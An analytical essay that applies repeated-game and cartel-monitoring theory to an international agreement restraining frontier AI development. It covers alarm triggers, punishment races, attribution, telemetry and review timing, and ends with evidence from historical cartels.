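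The MIT slides that criticise permanent punishment offer another way to soften it. After a bad signal, the players hold a public lottery to decide whether to punish forever or keep cooperating. In the running example, a 15-month race has the same effect as a 26% chance of a permanent one. Governments would probably find a fixed suspension easier to defend than a lottery.

### Where should the alarm be set?

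So far α and β have been fixed, but inspectors would have some control over both. They could report every oddity, which would catch more cheating but also accuse more honest states, or they could wait for strong evidence. Suppose they summarise each month's evidence in a score. In honest months the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A secret advance raises the mean to 1. An alarm goes off if the score passes a trigger level, and the table gives the shortest race that deters cheating at each level.

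| Trigger level | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Shortest race that deters | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 6 months | 103 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 7 months | 120 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 10 months | 133 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 24 months | 140 |
| 2.9 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 85 months | 143 |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 2.3% | none | – |

A higher trigger means fewer but longer races. In this example, the agreement becomes more valuable as the trigger rises, because the likelihood ratio rises from about 3 in the top row to 15 at a trigger of 2.9. At 3.0, the alarm catches so few cheats that even a permanent race can't deter cheating. In Green and Porter's model, the firms choose both the trigger price and the length of the price war. Brandao, Guimarães and Seixas, in *The Relationship between Trigger Price and Punishment Period in Green and Porter*, set out to derive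 how one should depend on the other.

The highest-value rule in the table is also the most fragile. If a secret program shifted the average score by 0.9 instead of 1, members using a trigger of 2.0 could restore deterrence by extending the race from 10 months to 13, but at a trigger of 2.9, no race would be long enough. Nobody has measured how much a secret AI program would change such a score, so a somewhat lower trigger would be safer, even though it would cause more false alarms. The table compares only rules with a single trigger and a race of fixed length, and other punishment rules may do better.

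Better evidence adds more to the agreement's value than a better trigger does. If one source raises a false alarm in 10% of honest months and detects cheating in 50% of dishonest ones, a four-month race deters cheating and the agreement is worth 122 points. If members acted only when two such sources agreed in the same month, and the sources' errors were unrelated, the false-alarm rate would fall to 1% and the detection rate to 25%. The race would have to last five months to deter cheating, but the agreement would be worth 145 points. Most of that gain would disappear if both sources relied on the same satellite images or the same informant, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

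The members can also change what they agree to. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter 1981, published 1983) studies which trigger price and length of price war are best for the firms. Porter finds that the firms should generally produce more than the output that would maximise their joint profit in a single period. The best output never falls when the number of firms grows or when demand becomes more variable. With very many firms, it reaches the competitive level and the cartel achieves nothing. Green and Porter explain that firms that give up some profit in normal periods need fewer or shorter price wars to keep one another in line.

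For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a slightly higher capability ceiling than the members would choose if they could verify everything. Suppose raising the ceiling cut the payoff from restraint only from 3 to 2.95, but the payoff from a secret advance from 5 to 4.5, because a cheater would gain less over a partner that was allowed to do more. At a trigger of 1.5, the shortest race that deters cheating would fall from seven months to five, and the agreement's value would rise from 120 to 124 points. The gain depends on those assumed payoffs. A higher ceiling would also bring every member closer to the capabilities the agreement is meant to prevent, which could make a breakout quicker.

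### How far the cartel comparison goes

A price cut is a small, repeatable form of cheating. It earns the cheater some extra profit that month, and the advantage soon disappears if the cheating stops. The alarm model treats a secret advance the same way, with a gain of 2 points for each month of cheating and nothing carried over. In a real program the lead may widen from month to month, but the evidence can accumulate too. Stigler pointed out that chance becomes a less plausible explanation when a fluctuation keeps recurring. Inspectors who kept a record of weak signs over a year should therefore do better than the monthly alarm, which ignores earlier months.

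A price war is also reversible, since firms can raise their prices again. Two states that had raced for ten months could not unlearn what they had discovered, and they might not agree on a new ceiling. Suppose each race carried a one-in-five chance that the states never returned to restraint. With the trigger at 2.0, that risk would strengthen deterrence so much that a one-month race would be enough to deter cheating. But if the states kept to a ten-month race, the value of the agreement would fall from 133 points to 122, because every false alarm would carry the same risk.

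Green and Porter limit their model to stable industries in which firms have an accurate idea of one another's costs. Governments know much less about the value of a rival's AI program, and that value may change quickly. They would also have trouble measuring how often their alarm was wrong. A cartel with weekly price data can build a long record, but an inspectorate with a 1% monthly false-alarm rate would wait more than eight years, on average, to see one false alarm. It might also have no past cases of detected cheating from which to estimate the detection rate.

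The firms also see the same price, so they all know when a price war has begun and when it is over. A government may have intelligence that its partner lacks or that it would not want to reveal. In Green and Porter's model, a low price also doesn't implicate any particular firm, so the punishment falls on all of them. Evidence about an AI program might identify one state, whose partners could then restrict its access to chips without themselves racing.

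People can also fake evidence. Stigler noted that buyers often invent a rival's low offer to win a discount, and that a seller accused of cutting prices may blame a disobedient subordinate. A third country that wanted an AI agreement to fail could plant signs of a secret program, and a government caught cheating could blame a private company. Green and Porter's calculation of how often price wars occur assumes that misleading signals come from random changes in demand, so it does not cover deliberate deception.

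Finally, the model requires members to punish a partner they believe is innocent. Firms have a selfish reason to join a price war once their rivals have started one. A government is much less certain to follow through, because it would have to explain to its public why it was abandoning restraint over an alarm it thought was probably false.

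## What is the best punishment rule for a noisy signal?

Green and Porter's firms choose a trigger price and the length of a price war, and the alarm examples so far use the same design. Members of an AI agreement could choose many other rules, such as racing for longer after a second alarm than after the first, or ending a race early if the evidence improved. There are too many rules to compare one by one, because a complete rule specifies what happens after every possible sequence of signals.

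Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, avoid this problem by first finding which payoffs the players could reach and then working out the rules.

### A payoff now and a promise for later

At any moment, an agreement gives a state this month's payoff and the prospect of everything that follows. The prospect depends on the signal, because members will behave differently after an alarm than after a quiet month. An agreement therefore works like a promise of one future value if the alarm goes off and another if it doesn't. With values written as monthly averages, so that 150 points at δ = 0.98 becomes 3 and a permanent race becomes 1,

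value now = (1 − δ) × this month's payoff + δ × expected promised value.

The promises work only if cheating this month brings a state no more than this value. They must also be credible. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, compares the problem to an employer who motivates a worker with rewards and penalties. An employer can pay money under a contract that a court can enforce, but states in a repeated game can offer each other only their own future behaviour. Each promised value must therefore be one that the states could reach by continuing to play.

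Pearce and his co-authors turn this requirement into a test. A set of values is *self-generating* if the players can support each value in it with some action today and promised future values from the same set. Players can achieve every value in such a set. They start at one value, take the action that supports it, observe the signal and move to the value promised for that signal. That value is also in the set, so it has its own action and promises, and the players can repeat these steps indefinitely.

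For an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 10%, we can test the set that contains only the values 1 and 2.78. The value 1 is easy to support because, if both states race this month and expect to race next month whatever the signal, neither gains by holding back alone.

To support 2.78, both states keep restraint. After a quiet month the promise is 2.78 again. After an alarm they hold a public lottery with a 25.5% chance of a permanent race, so the promise is worth 2.32 on average. A state that complies gets

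0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.99 × 2.78 + 0.01 × 2.32) = 2.78,

and a state that cheats gets

0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × (0.90 × 2.78 + 0.10 × 2.32) = 2.78.

Cheating brings no gain, so the set passes the test.

An agreement cannot give a state an average of 3, because both sides would have to keep restraint every month, including the months after an alarm. Alarms would then have no consequences, and both sides would cheat. An average of 2.9 is also impossible, because it allows a loss of at most 0.20 after each alarm, and deterrence requires a loss of 0.45.

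The same reasoning gives a method for finding the best value. The method starts with a range that is certainly too wide, such as 1 to 3, and calculates the highest value that promises from that range could support, which is 2.996. Repeating the calculation with a range of 1 to 2.996 gives 2.991. After 100 rounds the top of the range has fallen to 2.81, and it eventually settles at 2.78.

### Why the best rule uses extremes

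The example needs only two promises, the best value and the worst. Pearce and colleagues show that this property, which they call "bang-bang", holds much more widely. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an efficient equilibrium must use extreme values after every history. In a symmetric agreement, where all members always do the same thing, the extremes are the best and worst equilibrium values.

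*The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), a blog post that quotes a later survey by Pearce, explains why firms in a cartel do better to punish severely and rarely. A mild punishment deters cheating only if firms impose it after a wider range of signals, including weaker evidence that often appears when everyone has complied.

The score example in the previous section follows this pattern. Raising the trigger level from 2.0 to about 2.99 and making the ten-month race permanent increases the agreement's value from 133 points to 144, the most any symmetric rule can achieve at δ = 0.98. A false alarm would then occur about once in 60 years. The same post reports Porter's finding that the best price war is often a permanent one. But a rule with a trigger of 2.99 would be even more fragile than the one at 2.9.

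The three economists had applied the idea to Green and Porter's cartel in a 1986 paper. According to the post, the best symmetric rule uses only two output levels and two ranges of prices. Firms produce the cooperative output until the price leaves the first range, then produce the war output until the price leaves the second.

Unlike in Green and Porter, the length of the price war depends on what the firms observe during it instead of being fixed, and the war can be harsher than ordinary competition. Firms will accept heavy losses for a while if cooperation follows, but each is tempted to avoid its share by producing less, so the others need evidence that it is taking part.

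In the running example, this freedom adds almost nothing because the alarm has only two readings and no punishment is worse than a permanent race, in which a state can always get 1 point a month. It would help more if members had a harsher sanction, such as a joint embargo on chips that also hurt the countries imposing it. Members would be tempted to break the embargo secretly, so the best rule would probably restore cooperation only once the evidence suggested that everyone had enforced it.

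### The ceiling on symmetric cooperation

How much value must false alarms destroy, even under the best symmetric rule? Let g be the one-month gain from cheating, which is 5 − 3 = 2 in the running example, and let an alarm cost each member L points. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from α to β, so it costs the cheater (β − α)L on average. Deterrence requires

(β − α)L ≥ g, so the smallest sufficient loss is L = g / (β − α).

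Honest members also suffer this loss, with probability α each month. The average cost to them is αL = αg / (β − α). Dividing top and bottom by α gives the highest value that symmetric cooperation can reach:

ceiling = restraint payoff − g / (β/α − 1).

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Loss each alarm must cause | Ceiling per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 22 points | 2.78 |
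| 1% | 4.04% | 4.04 | 66 points | 2.34 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 40 points | 1.00 |

In the top row, members lose 0.22 points a month to false alarms and keep most of the benefit of restraint. In the middle row, only a permanent race is a large enough punishment at δ = 0.98, so the ceiling equals the value of the harshest rule in the previous section. In the bottom row, false alarms cancel the entire 2 points a month that members gain from restraint, so the agreement is no better than a race.

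The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so more patience doesn't raise the ceiling. At δ = 0.98, the lottery in the top row needs a 25.5% chance of a permanent race. At 0.998 it needs only 2.5%, because a permanent race is about ten times as bad for the more patient state. But it is also that much worse for honest states when the lottery triggers one, which cancels the benefit of the lower chance. Patience matters only for reaching the ceiling, which requires a δ of at least 0.926 in the top row and 0.98 in the middle one.

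Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, derives the same limit for two partners who each choose between effort and shirking. In his example, joint effort gives each partner 2, a partner who shirks gains 1, and a good signal has probability p if both work and q if one shirks. The best symmetric value is 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q). With 1 − p as the false-alarm rate and 1 − q as the detection rate, this is the formula above.

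Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, had already found a case in which even very patient players lose some of the gains from cooperation. Two partners contribute effort to a project, and the probability of success equals their combined effort. Each sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the other worked. For one value of the cost of effort in their model, a partner earns about 0.27 in a single round and could earn 0.36 if both worked efficiently. Repetition raises the average payoff to 0.30 at most, however close δ is to 1. This limit applies to every equilibrium of the repeated game, including those with asymmetric rules.

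The ceiling applies when the two error rates are fixed. If inspectors produce a detailed score, patient members can wait for rarer, stronger evidence with a higher likelihood ratio. In the score example, raising δ from 0.98 to 0.998 lifts the best symmetric value from 2.87 to 2.94. The trigger would then be so high that a false alarm would occur about once in 1,500 years. No inspectorate could check an error rate that low, so governments probably could not rely on much of this gain.

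The best rule also requires members to know how patient their partners are. If they set the lottery at 25.5%, the rate for states with a δ of 0.98, and δ is really 0.998, cheating is still unattractive but the agreement is worth only 1.88 a month instead of 2.78. If they set it for a δ of 0.998 and δ is really 0.98, the punishment is too weak to deter cheating. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies that must remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. It finds that this requirement excludes few outcomes when players observe one another's actions perfectly, but can be very restrictive when the evidence is noisy. Governments rarely know how long their partners expect an agreement to last, so a rule that works for a range of discount factors may be worth some loss of value.

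Less punishment is called for when members hide their circumstances rather than their actions. In *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002), firms can see one another's prices but not one another's costs. A scheme that lets low-cost firms charge less tempts every firm to claim low costs, so firms need price wars or distorted prices to deter false claims. Among symmetric schemes, sufficiently patient firms do best with no price wars, and under fairly general conditions they charge one fixed price whatever their costs. An AI agreement would face a similar choice if it let members exceed the capability ceiling when they reported a special need, such as urgent medical research. A uniform ceiling would waste some opportunities but give members no reason to exaggerate their needs.

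### Moving value instead of destroying it

The ceiling exists because an alarm makes everybody worse off. If a suspected cheater instead compensated the others, it would lose as much but the group as a whole would lose nothing. Two states with a single shared alarm can't use compensation this way. If A must pay B after every alarm, A has a reason to comply, but B has an extra reason to cheat, because its cheating sets off more alarms and so brings it more payments. Wolitzky uses this argument to explain why his partners remain well short of full cooperation even if the rule treats them differently.

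*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) identifies the kind of evidence that solves the problem. A folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain almost any possible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. This version holds for noisy public signals if the signals can distinguish between players, meaning that no way of cheating by one player produces the same pattern of signals as any way of cheating by another.

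Suppose three states, A, B and C, build frontier AI together and promise not to run rival national programs. As before, each earns 3 a month if all comply, gains 2 from a month of cheating, and earns 1 in a race. Inspectors raise an alarm in 3% of months when everyone complies and in 12% when one member cheats.

Without attribution, inspectors can tell only that the project's chips or staff seem to be being diverted. The alarm goes off in 12% of months whether the cheater is A, B or C, so it gives no information about who cheated. All three must be punished alike, and the ceiling is 3 − 2/(4 − 1) = 2.33.

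In the case with attribution, each member's chips carry separate records, and inspectors say whose records look wrong. When nobody cheats, they wrongly accuse each member in 1% of months. If member A cheats, they accuse A in 10% of months and B and C in 1% each. An accused member loses 22.2 points, which the other two share.

Cheating raises A's chance of paying by nine percentage points, so its expected payment rises by 9% of 22.2, or 2 points, which equals its gain from cheating. If everyone complies, each member expects to pay and receive 0.22 points a month, so each still averages 3. Attribution is therefore worth 0.67 points a month to each member, or 33 points in total at δ = 0.98. The accused member must also be willing to pay. If refusal means a permanent race, the member would lose 98 points to avoid paying 22.2, so it does better to pay.

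The formal condition requires more than a different alarm rate for each cheater. Suppose the anonymous alarm went off in 12% of months if A cheated but only 8% if B did. An 8% rate would not identify B as the culprit, because A could also produce it by cheating in five months out of nine. Levin's version of the condition rules this out by requiring that no pattern of signals one member can produce by cheating could also come from another member's cheating. Wolitzky points out that this takes at least three different signals when each of two members has two possible actions. An alarm that only rings or stays silent therefore cannot meet the condition, however accurate it is.

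Checking members two at a time is enough, since a group can build its payments from transfers between pairs. Songzi Du pointed out an error in the original proof of this step, and Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin give a correct proof in *Erratum*.

### How good must attribution be?

Inspectors will sometimes blame the wrong member. In the next table, the alarm still goes off in 12% of months when one of the three members cheats and in 3% when none does, but the accusation becomes less reliable with each row. A cheater may receive a payment when an innocent partner takes the blame, so the payment must be larger. The last column gives the lowest δ at which an accused member would pay instead of accepting a permanent race.

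| Share of accusations that are correct when one member cheats | Cheater accused | Each innocent member accused | Payment needed | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10% | 1% | 22 points | 0.917 |
| 67% | 8% | 2% | 33 points | 0.943 |
| 50% | 6% | 3% | 67 points | 0.971 |
| 42% | 5% | 3.5% | 133 points | 0.985 |
| 33% | 4% | 4% | none works | – |

Poor attribution doesn't lower the value of the agreement as long as members are patient enough to make the large payments that weak evidence requires. At δ = 0.98, the three states could still average 3 points a month with inspectors who were right only half the time, but the value drops to 2.33 once accusations are no better than random. Patience doesn't help in this way under symmetric punishment.

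The political difficulty may be greater than the table suggests. If the agreement works, nobody cheats and every accusation is false. A government in the 50% row would have to hand over the equivalent of 33 months of the agreement's benefits for something it hadn't done, and then stay in the agreement.

Naming the suspect matters more as membership grows. Suppose inspectors wrongly suspect each honest member in 1% of months and catch a cheater in 10%, but publish only that someone is under suspicion. Each new member then adds false alarms for everybody, and the ceiling on the average payoff under symmetric punishment falls from 2.33 with three members to 1.63 with six. At δ = 0.98, no symmetric punishment deters cheating in a group of seven, and with nine or more members none would work however patient the members were. If inspectors named the suspect, payments could keep the average payoff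 at 3 in a group of any size. Wolitzky (2026) finds a related limit in large groups, where cooperation becomes impossible if members generate too little information per head relative to the discount rate. The conditions are much more severe for rules that are symmetric or close to it.

Inspectors might withhold a suspected violator's name, for example to protect an informant. Athey and her co-authors note that firms face the same restriction in procurement auctions where the buyer announces the winning bid but not the winner. In both cases, only symmetric punishment is possible.

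*Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* models firms that keep their prices private but can see how much each of them sells, as in the lysine and vitamins cartels. In that model, no symmetric punishment can sustain any collusion. A rule that does work is for firms that sold more than their quota to compensate those that sold less, which they could do by buying from them. In a joint AI project, the closest equivalent would be computing time. A member under suspicion could give up part of its share of the project's chips to the other members for a fixed period.

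States under a restraint agreement have no shared pool to divide, so a suspect would have to compensate its partner with money or future behaviour. For example, it could hold back for a month while its partner advanced openly. In the running example, the suspect would lose 3 points and its partner would gain only 2. This wastes some value, but less than a month of racing, in which both states lose 2 points. Wolitzky notes that such losses can become very small when players are patient. However, the model counts only the members' payoffs, and an open advance would also bring some of the danger that the limit was meant to prevent.

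Radner and colleagues describe a situation in which payments work even if an alarm can't tell two suspects apart. If only one player's conduct is hidden, the other can absorb the rewards and penalties. A state that had opened its laboratories completely could pay a less transparent partner a small sum after each quiet month and collect a large one after an alarm. The payments would balance out if the partner complied, and the open state couldn't profit by cheating because everyone would see it. This arrangement would make full cooperation possible.

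Payments give the other members a reason to want a guilty verdict. In the three-member project, every accusation against A brings B and C 11 points each, whether or not it is true. The theorem assumes that nobody can influence the signal except by cheating or complying, so it would not cover inspectors who relied on B and C for evidence.

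## Does faster or more frequent information always help?

Members of an AI agreement could try to shorten the detection lag by making chips report their activity every second. If those reports were conclusive, faster reporting would always help, because punishment would begin sooner. But one second of noisy data provides almost no evidence, and members who react to it will often punish a state that has complied.

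*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom 1991) separates three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players must hold their actions fixed, and a shorter lag in reporting accumulated information. In an AI agreement, these would correspond to more patient governments, states that can start or stop secret work more often, and inspectors who release their findings more often. When players observe one another perfectly, all three have the same effect, because the fixed-lag condition depends only on the discount rate multiplied by the lag, and halving either has the same result. With noisy evidence, the three changes can have different effects.

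### Alarms and reassurances

Some signals, such as a tip from an informant or an alert that someone has tampered with a chip, are bad news, meaning that they arrive more often when somebody cheats. Others, such as a clean inspection report, are good news and arrive more often when everyone complies.

Suppose tips reach the inspectors at random, at an average rate of 0.01 a month if both states comply and 0.10 if one cheats. If states can change their conduct every day instead of every month, the chance of a tip in each period and the gain from cheating for one period both fall to about a thirtieth of their monthly values. A tip is still about ten times as likely when a state cheats, so the punishment needed to deter cheating stays about the same size, and false tips harm honest states about as much each month as before.

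Now suppose the inspectors rely on clean reports, which arrive on average three times a month if both states comply and once a month if one cheats. Silence is then the only sign of cheating. A silent month has a probability of 5% if both comply and 37% if one cheats, so it is strong evidence. A silent day has a probability of 90% if both comply and 97% if one cheats, a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, far below the 2 that the running example requires. The ratio is below 2 for any period shorter than about ten days.

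The 1991 paper by Pearce and colleagues establishes both results for a repeated prisoners' dilemma. Sannikov and Skrzypacz later compared the two cases in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. They report that some cooperation survives very frequent decisions in the bad-news case, but that cooperation becomes impossible in the good-news case when periods are short enough, however low the interest rate.

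### When data never stops arriving

Sannikov and Skrzypacz study a third kind of evidence, a market price that fluctuates continuously, without sudden jumps. As in Green and Porter's cartel, the two firms see only this price, which doesn't reveal who overproduced. If the firms can also change their output very quickly, they cannot earn more than ordinary competitive profits. This remains true even if they treat each other differently after a bad signal or pay each other compensation.

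Cutting the time between decisions to a quarter also cuts the gain from cheating in each period to a quarter. But the evidence in each period gets much weaker, so when periods are very short, the chance of a false alarm in each one falls only by about half. With four times as many periods, false alarms become about twice as common overall, and as periods keep getting shorter, they eventually cancel out the whole benefit of cooperation.

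The next table applies this to the running example, together with the tips and clean reports above. Each entry is the highest average monthly payoff that symmetric punishment can support at δ = 0.98. The last column uses the inspectors' score from the earlier section. A month of cheating raises that score by one standard deviation, while a day of cheating raises a daily score by only 0.18 standard deviations.

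| Time between decisions | Tips (bad news) | Clean reports (good news) | Continuous noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.80 | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| 15 days | 2.79 | 1.84 | 2.70 |
| 7 days | 2.78 | 1 (race) | 2.35 |
| 3 days | 2.78 | 1 (race) | 1.52 |
| 1 day | 2.78 | 1 (race) | 1 (race) |

Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why acting on a monthly average instead of daily data fails if everyone can see the data as it arrives. A state can cheat after a run of reassuring days with little risk of pushing the average over the limit. It can also hold back after a run of worrying days to bring the average down, and its partner will hold back too. Each state cheats more at the start because it expects the other to share the burden of any correction.

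In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, firms that change output 100 times a year can raise their profits by at most 1.5% above the competitive level, whereas a perfect cartel would raise them by 12.5%. Very slow decisions are also bad for a cartel, because each act of cheating lasts longer. Collusion is most profitable at an intermediate speed, a prediction that *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, tests in the laboratory.

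The lysine cartel seems to have run into this problem. Its members first set a target price, but when prices fell they could not tell who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month. This data was slower, but it identified individual firms, which allowed the cartel to enforce the kind of compensation described earlier.

### One verdict for many months

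If inspectors hold back their monthly results and release them together, one threat can deter cheating in several months at once. The source described earlier raises a false alarm in 10% of honest months and detects cheating in 50% of dishonest ones. With monthly reviews, each member loses at least 0.5 points a month to false alarms.

Now suppose the members race only if the alarm went off in all six months of a half-year. Cheating in any one month makes that outcome five times as likely, and cheating in a second month multiplies the probability by five again. The threat that deters cheating in the first month therefore also deters it in the other five. The members now lose 0.5 points per half-year to false alarms, and the average payoff rises from 2.50 to 2.91.

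However, the chance of six false alarms in a row is one in a million. The punishment would have to take away about 564,000 points to deter anyone, but a permanent race takes away at most 100. Obara and Bhaskar (2019) note in *Reputation and Information Lag* that the 1991 construction approaches full cooperation as the blocks get longer. In this example, even a six-month block would work this way only if states cared about payoffs more than 20,000 years away.

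Members with δ = 0.98 need a more lenient standard of proof. The table compares monthly reviews, in which any alarm starts a race, with two kinds of six-monthly review, in which a race starts after at least two or at least three alarms out of six. All three rules use the same evidence.

| | Monthly, any alarm | Six-monthly, two alarms | Six-monthly, three alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing a review if both comply | 10% | 11.4% | 1.6% |
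| Chance if one state cheats for one month | 50% | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| Chance if one state cheats throughout | 50% | 89.1% | 65.6% |
| Shortest race that deters | 4 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Value of the agreement | 122 | 134 | 140 |

Monthly reviews can't match the other two columns, because the agreement is worth at most 125 points if members see every result at once, even with the best symmetric rule. With six-monthly reviews, a cheater faces punishment later and less often for a single bad month, but honest states also face it much less often. The two-alarm rule produces a false conviction about once in 53 months of cooperation, compared with once in ten under monthly reviews. The three-alarm rule is worth slightly more, but it requires governments to race for eight years after a verdict that could be wrong.

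The inspectors must keep the monthly results secret until the review. If a state learned that the first five months had produced no alarms, it could cheat in the sixth with no risk, because one alarm would not be enough to convict it. If it learned that two alarms had already gone off, it could keep cheating without adding to its punishment.

Obara and Bhaskar extend the idea to signals that each arrive after their own delay instead of in a batch. They model a firm whose customers learn about product quality late. For a sufficiently patient firm, a longer lag raises the best possible payoff, because false alarms reduce it less the longer the first piece of news takes to arrive. If their formula applied to the same noisy source, the average payoff would rise from 2.50 with no lag to 2.75 with a one-month lag. These figures are only a guide, because the firm in their model faces a series of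 one-time customers instead of another long-lived player.

They also find that an unpredictable lag is worse than a steady one with the same average. If half the signals arrived immediately and half after two months, the payoff would be 2.71. The earlier result for certain proof was the opposite, with a random delay deterring cheating better than a fixed one. With noisy evidence, a delay helps only while the members have nothing to react to, and a random lag will probably bring some news early.

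### Evidence that is late for everyone

Delays can also be unplanned. Fudenberg and colleagues ask whether patient players can still cooperate when signals arrive at different times and no player knows what the others have seen. To answer this, they divide the game into separate "threads". If all evidence arrives within five months, there are six threads, and evidence about January affects conduct only in July, the following January, and so on. Each thread works like a game without lags, except that players discount by δ⁶ from one turn to the next, which is 0.886 when the monthly discount factor δ is 0.98.

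With the noisy source above, the threads support the same 2.50 points a month as immediate evidence would. But an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% detection rate would no longer deter cheating at δ = 0.98. That would require a δ of about 0.987. Members gain nothing from the lag here, because each month's conduct is judged separately.

The problem is harder if signals can be arbitrarily late or never arrive. For this case, Fudenberg and colleagues let the players tell one another what they have seen, and the players return to the uncooperative outcome in a thread if their reports conflict. This works if signals seldom go missing and a player still waiting for one believes the others have probably received theirs. It also assumes that messages travel much faster than evidence, which may not hold for governments that must clear intelligence before sharing it.

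### Telemetry, inspections and joint reviews

Chip telemetry, a stream of readings that chips would send about their own use, could contain all three kinds of evidence. A tampering alert is bad news, and members could respond to it quickly. A confirmation that a chip's records match its declared work is good news, so members should treat silence as a warning only once they would have expected several confirmations. Total power readings resemble the cartel's market price and would be safer to judge over months.

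Periodic inspections can help even when telemetry is continuous. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider a survey that an independent agency publishes at fixed intervals while price data arrive continuously. If the survey's errors are unrelated to those in the price, the firms can ignore the price and base their punishments on the survey. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise base punishments on inspections every few months, provided that the inspections added information to the telemetry.

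A joint review would be harder to organise, because each government would have to trust the others not to look at the results early. In the same paper, firms that can secretly choose how often to check prices each check as often as possible, which destroys the collusion. Governments with direct access to the data would probably do the same. An independent body could hold the readings and release only its verdict, but it would not control the members' own satellites and informants.

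Unlike a market price, each telemetry reading can identify the chip's owner, so payments from a suspected cheater to its partners might work even though they fail in the cartel model. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect such payments to help little if the signals about the two parties remain closely related.

### What a cheater gains before the review

A six-monthly review also lets a secret program run for up to six months without interruption. In the table above, that does no harm, because the cheater gains only 2 points a month and its losses from a later race can outweigh those gains. When the evidence is conclusive, as in the earlier analysis of detection lags, pooling adds nothing, so waiting has only disadvantages.

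More frequent reviews can work better when cheating produces a lasting gain. Suppose six uninterrupted months of secret work gave a state a lead worth 50 points that no later race could take away. Under monthly reviews, the program would have about a 3% chance of getting through the first five reviews without an alarm. Extending the race from four months to six would be enough to deter it, and the agreement would still be worth 114 points. Under six-monthly reviews, the program would finish before anyone saw the evidence. Cheating would be worth 57 points, counting the monthly gains and the discounted value of the lead. The heaviest punishment available, a permanent race after three alarms, would take away only 51 points on average, so no race would be long enough to deter cheating, however many alarms the members required before starting one.

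Quarterly reviews would do better than either. At least one would take place before the program could finish, and inspectors could still judge three months of evidence together. If two alarms in a quarter started a 55-month race, a state would have no reason to attempt the program, and the agreement would be worth 127 points. But a quarterly review would also come too late for a program that needed only two months.

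## Do cartels and laboratory players behave as the models predict?

The models predict that members of an agreement will sometimes punish one another because of bad luck rather than cheating, and that cooperation will usually shrink as evidence becomes noisier or slower. No AI agreement exists to test these predictions on, but economists have studied the records of real cartels and run experiments in which students play repeated games for money.

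### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the East Coast. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel alternated between collusion and price wars. He rejected the hypothesis that the railroads behaved the same way throughout and that only demand and costs moved prices and quantities. He estimated that, with demand and costs held equal, rates were about two-thirds higher in collusive weeks than in price wars, and the railroads carried about a third less grain. Price wars were also frequent, occurring about as often as in Green and Porter's numerical example.

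This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show why the price wars began. A cartel that collapsed whenever its members cheated, and later re-formed, would produce much the same pattern. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore looked for the causes of the wars and for signs of secret price cuts. He compared Green and Porter's theory with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which prices fall during booms because cheating is most tempting then, and found some support for Green and Porter's.

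He also found two things that their model doesn't predict, according to the summary in Aoyagi and Fréchette's *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009). Several events made a price war significantly more likely, but the effect was too weak to deter cheating. Some railroads also seemed to cut prices in secret, whereas in the model nobody ever cheats. The railroads may have reacted to information missing from the data, or something other than the fear of price wars may have held the cartel together.

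Later work supports the idea that bad luck starts price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, traced the cartel's unstable periods to unexpected shocks in commodity markets, which no railroad had caused, rather than to regular cycles in demand. Berry and Briggs concluded from the same data that the railroads were more likely to have followed the flexible kind of rule Pearce and his co-authors recommend than Green and Porter's rule of fixed-length price wars.

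### Why other cartels broke down

American bromine producers colluded from 1885 to 1914, with interruptions. Their internal letters show that explicit threats of price wars helped persuade firms to cooperate. Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, found that imperfect monitoring did cause some of the wars, but that the wars were generally milder than the punishments Pearce and his co-authors had in mind. Firms used the more severe wars as a bargaining tactic to try to force a renegotiation of the agreement. A government could also suspend an AI agreement to bargain for better terms, and an inspectorate's alarm would give it a respectable reason to stop complying.

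*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006) surveys studies of many cartels. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the large samples, and the longest average came from Japanese export cartels with government support. Three episodes of cooperation among railroads in the American Midwest lasted 1.7 years on average, while the De Beers diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown.

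These figures suggest roughly what discount factor a cartel should use. With no other discounting, an expected life of five years implies a monthly δ of about 0.983, close to the running example. An expected life of 1.7 years implies 0.951, which, with the running example's payoffs, would cut the longest tolerable detection lag from 34 months to 13.

A single δ assumes that the chance of collapse is the same every month, but the evidence suggests that it varies. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted between four and six, and a few lasted much longer. An AI agreement might likewise face its greatest danger in the first year or so. The samples are biased, since prosecutors choose some cases, historians choose others, and the most successful secret cartels may never appear in either.

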